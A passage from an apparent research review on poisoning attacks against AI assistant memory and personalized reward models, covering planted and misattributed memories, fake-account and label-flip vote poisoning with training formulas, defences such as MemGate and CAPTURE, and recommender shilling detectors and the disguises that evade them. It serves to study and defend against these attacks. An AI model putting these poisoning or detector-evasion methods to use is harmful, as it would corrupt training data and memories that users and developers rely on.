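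Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, studied the own-account attack. The attacker uses ordinary conversation to plant harmless-looking memories, such as a job or a project, and later makes a harmful request that seems to fit them. The researchers tested six language models with three memory systems and with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The paper's text gives an average attack success rate of 3.9% without memory and between 18.2% and 24.6% with it, though its results for each model average 3.1% and between 19.4% and 23.1%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both since superseded, gave no harmful help without memory. With memory, GPT-5.1 gave it in 11% to 14% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 17% to 22%.

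These figures support the claim that memory weakens refusals, but not that a crafted history is worse than an honest one. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates with planted memories were 29.7%, 26.8% and 28.7% on the three memory systems. PS-Bench, the earlier study, reports the same rates, after rounding, for honest memories on those systems. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the two studies describe different automatic judges and their rates without memory are far apart, at 2.5% and 23.1%. If the later study reused the earlier figures, it compared results from two different judges, which would exaggerate the effect of memory. If it ran the same histories again, its "planted" memories were no different from honest ones.

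The paper's defence, MemGate, is a small neural network that sits between the memory store and the language model. Ordinary retrieval picks the memories whose wording is closest to the question. MemGate adjusts each memory's numerical representation to suit the question before comparing the two, so a memory can be worded like the question and still rank low. With GPT-4o-mini and OpenClaw, MemGate reduced attack success from 16.8% to 4.4%, and the agent's score on a test of useful recall rose slightly. The main experiments did not include an attacker who adapts to MemGate.

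A reward model that retrieves past comparisons or persona text for each question could use a similar filter, but LoRe has no retrieval step to add it to.

### False memories from documents

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied altered-history attacks in which the attacker can't access a person's account but can influence a document or web page that the person's assistant reads. The attacker wants the assistant to store a false statement about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand, that affects later conversations. The researchers call this sleeper memory poisoning.

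The attack works only if the assistant stores the statement, retrieves it later and acts on it. The paper measures each step separately, using 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. When the language model itself decided what to remember, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false statements about preferences and beliefs, and Kimi-K2.6 stored 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64% of these, but only 6.5% of the statements meant to change how it used tools. A separate memory manager usually stored fewer false statements. With GPT-5.5, for example, it stored 75% of those about preferences and beliefs.

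What happened next depended on whether the later request was related to the false memory. These are the ranges across the six models:

| Step | Related conversation (%) | Unrelated conversation (%) | Related agent task (%) | Unrelated agent task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system retrieved the memory | 90–95 | 3–8 | 94–98 | 13–18 |
| The model acted on it, once retrieved | 42–85 | 0–6 | 60–89 | 6–17 |
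| The whole attack succeeded | 41–74 | 0–1 | 3–66 | 0–5 |

The headline figure of 60% to 89% covers only related agent tasks in which the false memory was already in the prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried attacks on live assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi stored it in 22. The researchers chose these cases from attacks that had already worked, so the results confirm that real products have this problem but don't show how often a new attack would succeed.

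Warnings in the system prompt were an unreliable defence. On Kimi-K2.6, the best-optimized warning cut the storage rate for preferences and beliefs to 6.2%, but adapting the attack to the warning raised the rate to 64.6%.

These percentages can't be used to predict how often an outsider could alter a reward model's data, because a document that leads an assistant to write a false note doesn't normally add a vote on a pair of answers. The danger is more direct if the reward model's input includes the assistant's memories, because a false note can then affect the score. Even so, the experiments mostly concerned tastes and working habits, and a model that accepts a false preference for a brand may still refuse a harmful request.

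### A true preference stored under the wrong person

A false preference can enter memory without anyone lying. Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Is it my preference?*, simulated a social platform on which AI agents read each other's posts. In the attack, one agent truthfully reports its user's preference, and a second agent's memory system stores it as a preference of the second agent's user. This happens because the memory system misidentifies whom the word "user" refers to in a quoted conversation.

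The platform attached a correct source label to every post, and the label stayed with the text when the memory system processed it. Still, three memory systems that the researchers examined closely stored between 76% and 99% of the planted preferences as if they belonged to the reading agent's own user, with no mention of the other agent. Across five memory systems and six language models, the attack led agents to choose the attacker's tool in 92% of cases on average and to send it private information in 70%.

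The attacker's tool won much less often, only 8% to 9% of the time, when the stored entry named the right person. Bu and colleagues also asked a language model to review the posts for security problems. It flagged none of them, though it flagged every post that used the method from *Hidden in Memory*. The posts are true, so a reviewer looking for false statements would find nothing. The system therefore needs to record whom a preference is about as well as who published it.

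Votes on pairs of answers largely avoid this confusion, because each vote is tied to the account that cast it. The risk returns if a system infers preferences from conversation, as Poddar and colleagues hope VPL will one day do. Such a system could learn the wrong person's tastes even without an attacker, because people paste other people's emails into chatbots and ask for gift ideas for relatives.

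### Telling a change of taste from tampering

Rejecting every surprising entry would stop many attacks, but it would also reject real changes of mind. CAPTURE, a memory system by Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), tries to distinguish real changes from tampering by using the whole history. It is also a partial exception to the point that memory works only through text, because it picks the best of eight candidate answers using a reward model that was trained on comparisons and scores each answer in light of the stored memories. The exception is only partial because the attacks still enter as sentences, not as false comparisons.

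In CAPTURE, a small language model extracts any preference from each incoming message or document and notes whether it applies generally or only to one subject, and for how long. A second network, the gate, then decides whether to keep the existing belief, limit it to a certain setting, replace it, add a new one, quarantine the claim, or ask the user. CAPTURE asks only when the gate is very uncertain, at most about once in twelve interactions.

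Beliefs fade at different speeds. After nine days without confirmation, the basic decay formula leaves a lasting preference with 91% of its strength, a preference tied to one project with 41%, and a passing wish with 1%. To replace a lasting preference, the system requires two confident statements from the user in different sessions or three in the same session. A quarantined claim has no effect on answers, and CAPTURE drops it after 14 days if nothing confirms it, which is how most of the blocked attacks ended.

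The case for using the whole history rests on a short proof. Suppose a rule sees only where an entry came from and how long ago the user last confirmed the belief it contradicts. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between how often any pattern in these two facts occurs among real changes and among false entries. The rule can't accept real changes more often than false entries by more than $\delta$, so

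$$\text{share of false entries accepted}+\text{share of real changes rejected}\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

If an attacker imitates real changes perfectly, $\delta$ is zero and the two error rates add up to at least 100%, which is no better than guessing. Hossain and colleagues estimated $\delta$ at 0.335 on 480 matched pairs of real and false changes, so the error rates had to add up to at least 66.5%. A rule that checked only the source came close to that minimum, with a total of 67%. It accepted 21% of false entries and rejected 46% of real changes. A separate classifier that saw the whole history was right 83.5% of the time, so its two error rates added up to about 33%. The same inequality limits any statistical test for separating crafted comparisons from honest ones.

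The main experiment used 480 conversations with 96 simulated users. An attack counted as successful if the false preference entered memory and then changed an answer. These are the results for CAPTURE and two simpler rules:

| Result (%) | Use the newest relevant memories | Check the source | CAPTURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks through outside documents that succeeded | 56.8 | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| Attacks through altered summaries that succeeded | 48.7 | 11.6 | 10.0 |
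| Attacks in text the user pasted that succeeded | 49.2 | 43.6 | 17.5 |
| All attacks that succeeded | 51.6 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| All attacks that succeeded, when adapted to CAPTURE | – | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Real changes followed | 85.7 | 74.1 | 83.5 |

Checking an entry's source works well when the attacker's text arrives by an untrusted route. It fails when the user copies that text into the chat, because the system then labels the entry as the user's. The source is still useful as one clue among several, since removing it from CAPTURE raised attack success by 14 points.

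CAPTURE lost its security advantage over the source check when attackers had a copy of its weights and could choose the wording most likely to get past the gate. The small difference between the two in that test could be chance, though CAPTURE still followed more real changes. Much of CAPTURE's benefit came from its training labels rather than its design. A more ordinary network trained on the same labels let 15.9% of the original attacks through. In a replay of 40 real people's chat histories, with false entries added afterwards, 12% of attacks succeeded against CAPTURE and 15% against the source check, a difference too small to show that either is more secure.

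About a fifth of the attacks that succeeded against CAPTURE repeated a small shift over many turns. These attacks look just like a gradual change of taste, and Hossain and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem. Someone would probably use the same pattern to move a reward model's weights, with a long run of consistent votes.

CAPTURE assumes that the user is honest. In an own-account attack, the false preferences come from the account holder, who can repeat them in as many sessions as the system requires and lie when asked about them. Only CAPTURE's separate safety classifier could still help, because nothing in memory can change the limit it sets. On requests where the user's preferences conflicted with safety, removing this limit raised the share of harmful answers from 8% to 23%.

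Checking who wrote each entry would probably protect comparisons less than it protects memories. In own-account and fake-account attacks, the votes do come from the accounts named in the records. If malware votes in a user's name, the record wrongly lists that user as the source, and the check would not detect the error. It would catch only records that enter another way, such as from an outside dataset that the developer has merged with users' votes.

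### One sentence or many comparisons

An attacker can state exactly what they want in a sentence stored in memory but not in a vote, and they usually don't see the reward differences that determine how a vote changes the weights. To add a vote, an outsider also needs access to the victim's account or malware on their device, whereas one document may be enough to add a memory.

The number of comparisons an attack needs depends on the design, and none of these memory experiments measured it. In the earlier worked examples, it ranged from one, when nothing held the user's weights near their default, to 18 under a strong penalty, so designers cannot count on attacks needing many comparisons. Voting also has an advantage for someone attacking through their own account, because a system that simply records votes does not screen them, whereas an assistant may refuse to store a suspicious sentence,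 as Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did.

A false sentence in an assistant's stored memories is easier to find and delete than a bad comparison in a preference history. Someone who reads their stored memories may notice a brand they have never bought, but removing a bad comparison requires finding it among the votes and refitting the reward model's weights.

If a system turns a user's history into a written persona, an attacker may be able to influence that persona through votes, and also through a single sentence if the system builds it partly from conversations or memories. A developer can test the effect of a single sentence with little effort by adding a false one to a persona, rescoring the same pairs of safe and harmful answers, and comparing the change in the margin between their scores with the change caused by a true sentence of the same length.

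## How fake accounts could change the shared reward model

Fake accounts can affect every user if the developer trains the shared part of the reward model on those accounts' votes, whereas a false sentence or a crafted history in one account mainly affects that account. No published study appears to have measured this effect in a personalized reward model, so the concern is based on the published training formulas and on experiments with ordinary reward models.

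### From a false vote to a stranger's score

In LoRe, Bose and colleagues learn the basis rewards and the training users' weights together, by minimizing

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i}\log\bigl(1+\exp(-w_i\cdot d_{ij})\bigr)$$

where $m_i$ is the number of comparisons from account $i$ and $d_{ij}$ holds the differences in basis rewards for its $j$-th comparison. In their experiments, the basis rewards are a matrix multiplied by $e(x,y)$, a list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes from the prompt and the answer. Training changes only the matrix and the weights.

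Suppose a fake account $f$ votes for a harmful answer over a safe one. A training step of size $\alpha$ changes the matrix, and with the weights held still, the margin of a genuine user $u$ on some other pair changes by

$$\Delta\,\text{margin}_u=\frac{\alpha}{m_f}\,(1-p)\,(w_f\cdot w_u)\,(g_f\cdot g)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the false vote. The vector $g_f$ is $e$ for the answer the fake account chose minus $e$ for the one it rejected, and $g$ is $e$ for the safe answer minus $e$ for the harmful one in the genuine user's pair. If the two pairs are alike, $g_f\cdot g$ is negative, so the genuine user's margin falls even though that user never voted on anything similar.

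In LoRe, the product $w_f\cdot w_u$, which measured shared tastes in the segment-attack example, lies between 0 and 1 and reaches 1 only if both accounts put all their weight on the same basis reward. An ordinary reward model has a single basis reward, so the product is always 1. For a given $p$, one false vote therefore moves a LoRe user's margin at most as far as it would in an ordinary model.

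The factor $1-p$ is less reassuring. Training also adjusts the fake account's own weights, and if some basis reward already favours the harmful answer, the weights shift toward that basis reward. If it scores the harmful answer 4.6 higher, $p$ reaches 99% and the push on the shared part almost disappears. But if every basis reward ranks the pair correctly, no weights can make the model prefer the harmful answer, so $p$ stays below 50% and the vote keeps pushing on the basis rewards with more than half its full strength. False votes therefore push hardest during training on the pairs that no history can flip while the shared part is frozen.

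In PAL, a fake account's votes shift the prototypes that make up its ideal point, which also moves the ideal point of every other user who shares those prototypes. Bose and colleagues also describe versions of LoRe in which training adjusts earlier layers of the network. In those versions $e(x,y)$ itself changes, so a false vote can affect people who share no basis reward with the fake account.

### Counting accounts or counting comparisons

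LoRe's formula divides each account's loss by its number of comparisons, so every account has the same weight however often it votes. The usual formula for an ordinary reward model adds up the loss over all comparisons, so an account that votes twice as often has twice the weight. Take 9,900 honest accounts with 50 comparisons each, and add one of two attackers:

| Attacker | Share of the weight if every account counts equally | Share of the weight if every comparison counts equally |
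|---|---|---|
| 100 fake accounts with one vote each | 1% | 0.02% |
| One account with 5,000 votes | 0.01% | 1% |

Averaging within accounts makes each vote from the 100 fake accounts count 50 times as much as an honest one. The attacker has to create many accounts, but each looks like a newcomer who voted once and left. Counting every vote equally removes the fake accounts' advantage, but lets an attacker match the influence of 100 ordinary accounts by casting 5,000 votes from a single account, which is easy to notice.

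Bose and colleagues' results provide little evidence about which rule is better, because on two of their three datasets every training user supplied the same number of comparisons. A developer could probably change the rule without losing much accuracy, but nobody seems to have tested this on accounts with very different numbers of comparisons.

The fake accounts' share of the whole dataset can also understate their influence, because most honest comparisons concern other subjects. For those comparisons, $g_f\cdot g$ is close to zero, so they do little to counter the attack. Suppose only 200 of the 495,000 honest comparisons concern the attacker's subject. If every comparison counts equally, the 100 fake votes make up a third of the weight on that subject. If every account counts equally, the 200 honest comparisons have a combined weight of 4 against the attacker's 100, so the fake accounts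 have 96% of the weight.

### What false labels did to ordinary models

Researchers began actively studying attacks on ordinary preference data around 2024. Wu and colleagues needed to flip only 0.3% of the labels in a safety dataset for their attack. They named fake accounts as one way to submit false preferences, and none of the defences they tried worked consistently. PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark, tested many language models against poisoned preference data. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), its results showed a log-linear effect, in which a small increase in the share of poisoned data can change the models' answers disproportionately.

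Later experiments suggest that the choice of comparisons matters more than their number. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons after flipping between 0.5% and 5% of the labels. They either picked the labels at random or flipped those where the chosen answer was most clearly the safer one. To find these, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features people can interpret. The table gives the accuracy of their 1-billion-parameter model on RewardBench:

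| Labels flipped | Safety, random flips (%) | Safety, targeted flips (%) | Chat, random flips (%) | Chat, targeted flips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% (about 510) | 93.2 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 89.1 |
| 1% (about 1,020) | 91.9 | 79.7 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| 2.5% (about 2,550) | 92.0 | 78.1 | 88.3 | 87.7 |
| 5% (about 5,100) | 92.8 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 91.3 |

Random flips left safety accuracy almost unchanged, even at 5%. Targeted flips lowered it by 9 points at 0.5% and by more than 20 at 5%. Chat accuracy stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only general quality would have missed the drop. The 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with safety accuracy falling from 94.9% to 75.1%. Even the worst-hit model still ranked most safety pairs correctly. The attacker in this experiment could read and relabel the whole dataset, which someone with fake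 accounts could not do.

A geometric argument in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* helps explain why random flips do so little. In a simplified model, each flip adds a fixed arrow to the training gradient, whatever the model has learned so far. If no arrow is longer than $B$ and $\mu$ is the greatest similarity in direction between any two, $K$ flips can't shift the gradient by more than

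$$B\sqrt{K+\mu K(K-1)}$$

With $B=1$, 100 flips in unrelated directions shift it by at most 10, but 100 in the same direction can shift it by 100. False votes on one theme can therefore have a much larger effect than scattered errors, which largely cancel. A developer can compute each arrow's length before training, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* uses these lengths to decide which comparisons to remove or give less weight.

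The formula also guarantees that an attacker whose goal requires a larger shift than this will fail. The paper's experiments are less informative about how many flips a real attack needs. In one, the researchers chose seven of 50 comparisons, calculated the effect of flipping them, and checked that their algorithms could identify the seven from that effect. This shows that an attacker can find a small set of flips if one exists, but not that a small set can produce harmful answers.

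Sometimes an attacker can get nearly the same result with fewer flips. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, point out that when comparisons greatly outnumber the reward model's features, many different sets of labels produce the same fitted reward, so the attacker can choose the set that requires the fewest flips. They started from an attack that flipped 5% of the labels to make answers longer. Their method needed 20% to 30% fewer flips on a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, and 8% to 13% fewer on one of 73,907. Using fewer flips sometimes weakened the attack. On the larger dataset, one model's answers became 27% longer instead of 55%.

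In their simulations, this trick began to help an attacker once there were about five comparisons per feature. It would not have helped in LoRe's PRISM experiment, which had roughly 2,500 training comparisons and 4,096 features, but it might help on a service with millions of votes.

Fake accounts add votes instead of flipping existing labels, and an attacker would probably need more added votes than flips. A flip removes an honest label as well as adding a false one, so its push never fades. An added vote pushes with strength $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that vote, so its push weakens as the model learns to predict it.

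### Ordinary users' votes

Hillel and colleagues studied the attack most similar to the fake-account attack, because their attacker only writes prompts and votes on the model's responses. The prompts made the model choose at random between a true and a false statement, and the attacker voted for the false one. Roughly even odds help the attacker because the false statement appears often enough to vote for but is uncertain enough that the vote has a large effect. GPT-5, which they used only to test the prompts, gave the false statement 43% of the time.

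They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples, 200 of them false. Afterward it chose a false financial headline in 81% of two-option questions, up from 34%, while its score on a general-knowledge test hardly changed. Adding honest feedback did little to dilute the effect, as they had also found with 100 false examples among 10,000. Their explanation is that honest feedback on other subjects can't cancel the false votes because it pushes the model in unrelated directions, which fits the geometric argument.

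They pooled all the votes without regard to which account cast them. Suppose the 10,000 honest votes had come from people who each cast seven, the median in the Chatbot Arena data. When all votes are pooled, 100 false votes have 1% of the weight. If every account counts equally instead, those 100 votes have 0.07% of the weight when they come from one account and 6.5% when they come from 100. The paper's warning that a single user can change a model for everyone therefore depends partly on how the developer weights accounts.

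The effect also depends on the training method. The main experiments used KTO, which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is closer to reward modelling because it applies the Bradley-Terry formula to pairs. With DPO, the reported effect on questions about an invented animal was only 11% in two-option questions and 5% in open answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but the two-option figure with KTO was 51% to 65%.

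*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap between the answers models prefer and the answers they write. After DPO training with 10% poisoned pairs, two models preferred the attacker's answer on nearly all of those pairs, but wrote such answers much less consistently for new prompts. A developer can avoid the problem entirely by training with a fixed rule that checks the answer, where one exists, as in mathematics. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that such training uses no outside preference labels, so false votes can't enter it. Personalization can't avoid the problem this way because no rule can check what a particular person likes.

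### Several rounds of training

Because developers retrain their models, an attacker can vote again after each round. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) studies a platform that shows users several outputs and trains its next model on the ones they choose. In its attack scenario, a competitor pays people to choose badly. The model is still guaranteed to improve from round to round if the malicious users' tastes correlate positively with honest users' tastes, but not if the correlation is negative. Mixing in real data is not enough to restore the guarantee.

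Even without the guarantee, a few malicious users won't necessarily succeed. Suppose nearly all outputs are good, each user sees two, and an honest user who sees one good and one bad output picks the good one three times in four. If malicious users always pick the bad one, the choice formula implies that bad outputs still become rarer each round as long as fewer than a third of users are malicious. That share is hard to reach across a whole service but not on a rare subject. The 100 fake votes against 200 honest ones in the earlier example would reach it.

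Repeated rounds also give the attacker more harmful answers to vote for. If an early success raises the share of harmful answers from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the attacker can vote for one in about every 50 prompts instead of every 500.

### Does personalization contain the attack?

One view is that personalization isolates the attack. An ordinary reward model fits a single margin between two answers for all users. If 10% of the votes on a pair are false and the rest favour the safe answer, the best-fitting margin is $\log(0.9/0.1)\approx 2.2$, and more false votes reduce it further. A personalized model can give the fake accounts different weights and leave honest users' margins almost unchanged. The training formula treats a fake account as another person with unusual tastes, which these models are designed to handle. When Bose and colleagues simulated 1,000 training users with sharply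 different tastes, LoRe correctly predicted 93% of new users' choices, compared with 86% for an ordinary model.

The opposite view is that personalization gives the attack its own basis reward. In an ordinary reward model, honest votes on the same subject offset false ones. If only fake accounts use a basis reward, no honest votes offset theirs, so it can come to favour harmful answers strongly. Suppose the safe answer leads by 4 on the basis reward that honest accounts use and trails by 6 on the one that fake accounts use. For a genuine user with weight $w$ on the second, the safe answer's margin is $4(1-w)-6w$, which turns negative once $w$ exceeds 0.4.

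Genuine users could end up with weight on the fake accounts' basis reward without ever choosing anything harmful. As in the segment attack, the fake accounts could also vote for blunt answers on ordinary prompts. LoRe would then put weight on their basis reward for a newcomer who likes blunt answers. Newcomers have few other votes to correct this. In PRISM they had fewer than four comparisons on average, and a single comparison can put all the weight on one basis reward. The attacker could also use the new basis reward from their own account to flip pairs that no history could flip before.

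For this to happen, the model needs a spare dimension. The $P=WR$ table factorization roughly shows when it has one, because a least-squares fit keeps the $B$ directions that explain the most variation. Suppose four genuine tastes explain 60%, 25%, 10% and 3% of the variation, the fake accounts' votes explain 1%, and a fifth genuine taste explains 0.6%. The fake accounts get no direction of their own with $B=4$, but with $B=5$ they get the fifth, ahead of the real minority with the fifth taste. If every comparison counted equally and the fake accounts had one vote each, as in the earlier example, their 1% would shrink to about 0.02% and the real minority would get the fifth direction. LoRe's logistic fit won't follow this arithmetic exactly, but a larger $B$ and a larger share of the weight should both help the attacker.

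The isolation argument seems stronger for people with long histories, because their own votes determine their weights. For newcomers, amplification is the greater worry. Neither argument applies when all the basis rewards rank a pair correctly and there is no spare dimension. The false votes then affect basis rewards that honest people use, much as they would affect an ordinary reward model.

### An experiment that would decide between them

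A test could use the simulated users from Bose and colleagues' experiment, with 1,000 training users who supply 45 comparisons each. The target should be harmless, such as answers that mention an invented brand of tea, to avoid building a model that favours harmful answers. The researchers would add 0, 1, 10 or 50 fake accounts and train both an ordinary reward model and LoRe with several values of $B$, under each weighting rule. In some runs the fake accounts would vote only for the brand, and in others they would also imitate the tastes of one group of genuine users. The control accounts would cast the same ordinary votes but choose at random whenever the brand appeared.

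After freezing the shared part, the researchers would fit weights for 1,000 honest newcomers who had never seen the brand, using 1, 4, 9 or 45 comparisons each. They would then measure how often the answer with the brand outscores the same answer without it, and subtract the rate measured in a run without fake accounts. If personalization isolates the attack, this increase should be smaller under LoRe than in the ordinary model, even for newcomers with the imitated tastes. If it amplifies the attack, the increase should be larger for those newcomers, grow with $B$, and shrink as their histories get longer. An average over all newcomers could hide this effect, so the researchers would need to report the imitated group separately.

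All 1,000 newcomers in a run depend on the same trained model, so the number of runs matters more than the number of newcomers. Bose and colleagues repeated each experiment 20 times, which would be a reasonable minimum here. Researchers running this experiment should compare final scores instead of individual basis rewards, which may come out in a different order in each run. They should also use the reward model to pick the best of 16 candidate answers and count how often the brand appears in the picks, since a higher score may not change which answer is picked.

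### Similar users' ratings at the time of use

Fake accounts could influence P-GenRM without any retraining, much as they could with early nearest-neighbour recommenders. To find similar users, Zhang and colleagues convert each user's inferred preferences into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and search the group around the user's nearest prototype. This route doesn't depend on how accounts are weighted in training. If the system consults four similar users, the attacker needs only a few accounts that resemble the victim, even if there are millions of others.

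Suppose scores run from 1 to 10, and both the user's own preferences and those of honest neighbours put the safe answer 5 points ahead. A fake neighbour puts it 9 points behind. P-GenRM adds the user's own average to the neighbours' average, so with $k$ fake neighbours out of four the margin is

$$5+\frac{5(4-k)-9k}{4}=10-3.5k$$

and the attacker needs three of the four. If the user and the honest neighbours favour the safe answer by only 2 points, two fake neighbours are enough. Users in small groups are probably easier targets, because fewer genuine users compete to be their neighbours. In PRISM, the groups ranged from 18 samples to 930.

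A developer may be able to do without the neighbours. On Chatbot Arena, adding four similar users to eight of the user's own scores raised accuracy from 73.6% to 74.3%, a gain smaller than the error of about 1.6 points. On PRISM, accuracy rose from 65.8% to 67.5%. With 32 of the user's own scores and no neighbours, the model reached 75.6% on Chatbot Arena and 67.7% on PRISM, within half a point of the best results with neighbours. Leaving neighbours out takes some extra computation but removes this route completely.

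## Detecting crafted histories

Leaving out similar users' scores blocks one route of attack, but a developer who trains on users' votes still has to decide which votes to trust. Operators of recommender systems have the same problem, and researchers have been building detectors for them for about twenty years. Most of these detectors assume that because attackers design fake profiles to sway recommendations, those profiles should differ statistically from the profiles of people who rate what they like.

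### Four statistics for a rating profile

Rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA) measures how far a user's ratings lie from each item's average, and gives more weight to items that few people have rated. Williams, who tested detectors as well as attacks, writes it as

$$\text{RDMA}_u=\frac{1}{N_u}\sum_i\frac{|r_{u,i}-\bar r_i|}{n_i}$$

where $N_u$ is the number of items the user rated, $\bar r_i$ is item $i$'s average rating and $n_i$ is the number of ratings it has. Suppose a fake profile gives a 5 to a target film that has four ratings and an average of 2. It also rates 50 well-known films, with 400 ratings each, and stays within 0.4 of their averages. The target adds 0.75 to the sum, fifteen times as much as the other 50 films together, and the profile's RDMA is about 0.016. A genuine user who rated only well-known films, and differed from each average by 0.8, would score 0.002.

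But an honest fan of obscure cinema can score higher than the fake. If the fan has rated 45 of the well-known films in the same way, and differs from the average by one point on five films with only four ratings each, the score is 0.027. Weighted deviation from mean agreement (WDMA) divides by $n_i^2$ instead of $n_i$, so rarely rated items count for even more. That makes attacks on obscure items easier to see, but it also makes the fan look more suspicious.

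The degree of similarity with top neighbours (DegSim) is the average similarity between a profile and its $k$ closest neighbours:

$$\text{DegSim}_u=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v=1}^{k}s_{uv}$$

Researchers disagree about whether high or low values are suspicious. Williams expects fake profiles to score high, because the same method generates them all. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2015), in *Shilling Attacks Detection in Recommender Systems Based on Target Item Analysis*, expect them to score low, because randomly chosen filler doesn't match anyone's tastes. Both can be right, because a profile built from item averages correlates with almost everyone, while a long profile of random ratings correlates with hardly anyone. A detector that looks only for high values or only for low ones will therefore miss some attacks.

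Length variance compares the number of ratings in a profile with the average number $\bar N$:

$$\text{LengthVar}_u=\frac{|N_u-\bar N|}{\sum_v (N_v-\bar N)^2}$$

In Williams's tests, it was the most informative statistic for detecting random, average and bandwagon attacks, with WDMA second. But the tests included fake profiles that rated the whole catalogue. An attacker can evade detection by this statistic by rating about as many items as other users do.

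Zhou and colleagues add a step to clear honest users. They first list the profiles with high RDMA and low DegSim as suspects. They then find the items to which more than six suspects gave the top rating, and clear every suspect who gave none of those items the top rating. This removes many false alarms, but in their worked example, an honest user who gave the target a 5 stays on the list.

### Looking for a known attack, or for none in particular

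A detector can also look for signs of a specific attack model. To find average attacks, Williams treats each of a user's top-rated items in turn as the suspected target and calculates how far the remaining ratings are from the item averages. If they match the averages almost exactly, the profile is probably fake, because real people's ratings differ from the average on some items. To find segment attacks, Williams measures the gap between the user's top ratings and the average of all their other ratings. A profile with only 5s and 1s has the largest possible gap, 4. This gap was the most informative of 13 features for detecting segment attacks, but only the seventh most informative for detecting random attacks.

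Williams trained a classifier on 15 features of these kinds, using half of the ratings in the 943-user film dataset plus 19 sets of fake profiles, and tested it on the other half. It caught random and bandwagon profiles easily. Short average and segment profiles were harder to catch, and it missed most segment profiles when fakes were only 0.5% of accounts. It kept between about 97% and 99.5% of honest profiles. When 3% of honest profiles were excluded with no attack under way, the recommender's average prediction error rose only from 0.774 to 0.777, a difference that could be due to chance.

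Such a classifier needs examples of attacks for training. Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, wrote that detectors needed a lot of training data and still had low precision, meaning that many of the profiles they flagged were honest. The best-known detector that needs no labelled examples uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a table of data varies most. The detector gives each user a score for how strongly their ratings follow those directions. Genuine users score high because they share broad tastes, while fake profiles with random filler score near zero.

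*Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023) tests a version of the detector that flags the 10% of users closest to zero. Shams and Leith added fake users equal to 5% of the genuine ones, so at least half of the flagged users must have been genuine, even when the detector caught every fake.

### Watching the target over time

Another approach looks for items under attack and ignores who rated them. Williams adapted control charts from factory quality control to flag any film whose average rating lies more than three standard errors from the average for similar films. Once fakes reached 3% of accounts, this caught every promoted film among those with few ratings, and among those with a moderate number of ratings and a low average. It did worse on films that people already liked, since more high ratings barely change their averages.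 A second check compared ratings in each three-day interval with those from the first two months. It raised more false alarms but showed when an attack took place, which narrows the list of suspect accounts.

Gao, Tian and colleagues (2015) point out in *Item Anomaly Detection Based on Dynamic Partition for Time Series* that fixed time intervals are hard to choose. Long intervals dilute an attack with honest ratings, and short ones make ordinary variation look abnormal. Their method sets the boundaries by the gaps between ratings, so that a burst falls into one interval. It then uses a chi-square test to check whether the mix of ratings in that interval differs from the mix at other times. The method assumes that fake ratings are extreme and arrive within a short period, but an attacker can give moderate ratings over a longer period instead.

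### What disguise does to a detector

Williams tested three simple disguises: adding random noise to the filler ratings, shifting all of a profile's filler ratings up or down, and giving the target a 4 instead of a 5. Changing only the target's rating barely affected the classifier. Noise and shifting cut its detection of short average-attack profiles by more than 37%, and of random profiles meant to suppress an item by more than 50%. When no detector was running, the disguised profiles were almost as effective as the originals.

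The best result came from combining the classifier with a recommender that discounts users who have few rated films in common. With this combination, the largest change any tested attack made to a predicted rating was 0.06, compared with 0.86 for the basic recommender.

PCA has a different weakness. At ACM RecSys 2009, Cheng and Hurley showed that effective fake profiles don't have to resemble one another, and that attackers can easily disguise such profiles to avoid PCA. One way is to choose only popular items as filler, since genuine users tend to rate those too.

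Shams and Leith measured the effect on PCA and on two detectors that watch the target. The first of these flags ratings that lie far from the recommender's own predictions. The second, their own method, is called item vector deviation (IVD). In a factorization model, each item has a vector of learned qualities, and IVD recalculates the target's vector after each block of new ratings. If the vector has moved too far from where it started, relative to a reference group of users, IVD discards the whole block. These are the shares of average attacks that each detector caught in the 943-user film dataset:

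| Detector | Filler from the most popular 60% of films (%) | Filler from the most popular 20% (%) | The same, with the target rated 4 instead of 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction error | 100 | 100 | 51 |
| IVD | 100 | 100 | 86 |

PCA detected attacks perfectly at first, but it became useless after a change that has no downside for the attacker. IVD held up best because it measures how the ratings affect the model, not how the profiles look. But to catch nearly all of the disguised attacks, it had to wrongly reject about 35% of honest blocks. It also missed attacks with fewer than 1% fake profiles, which barely moved the item's vector.

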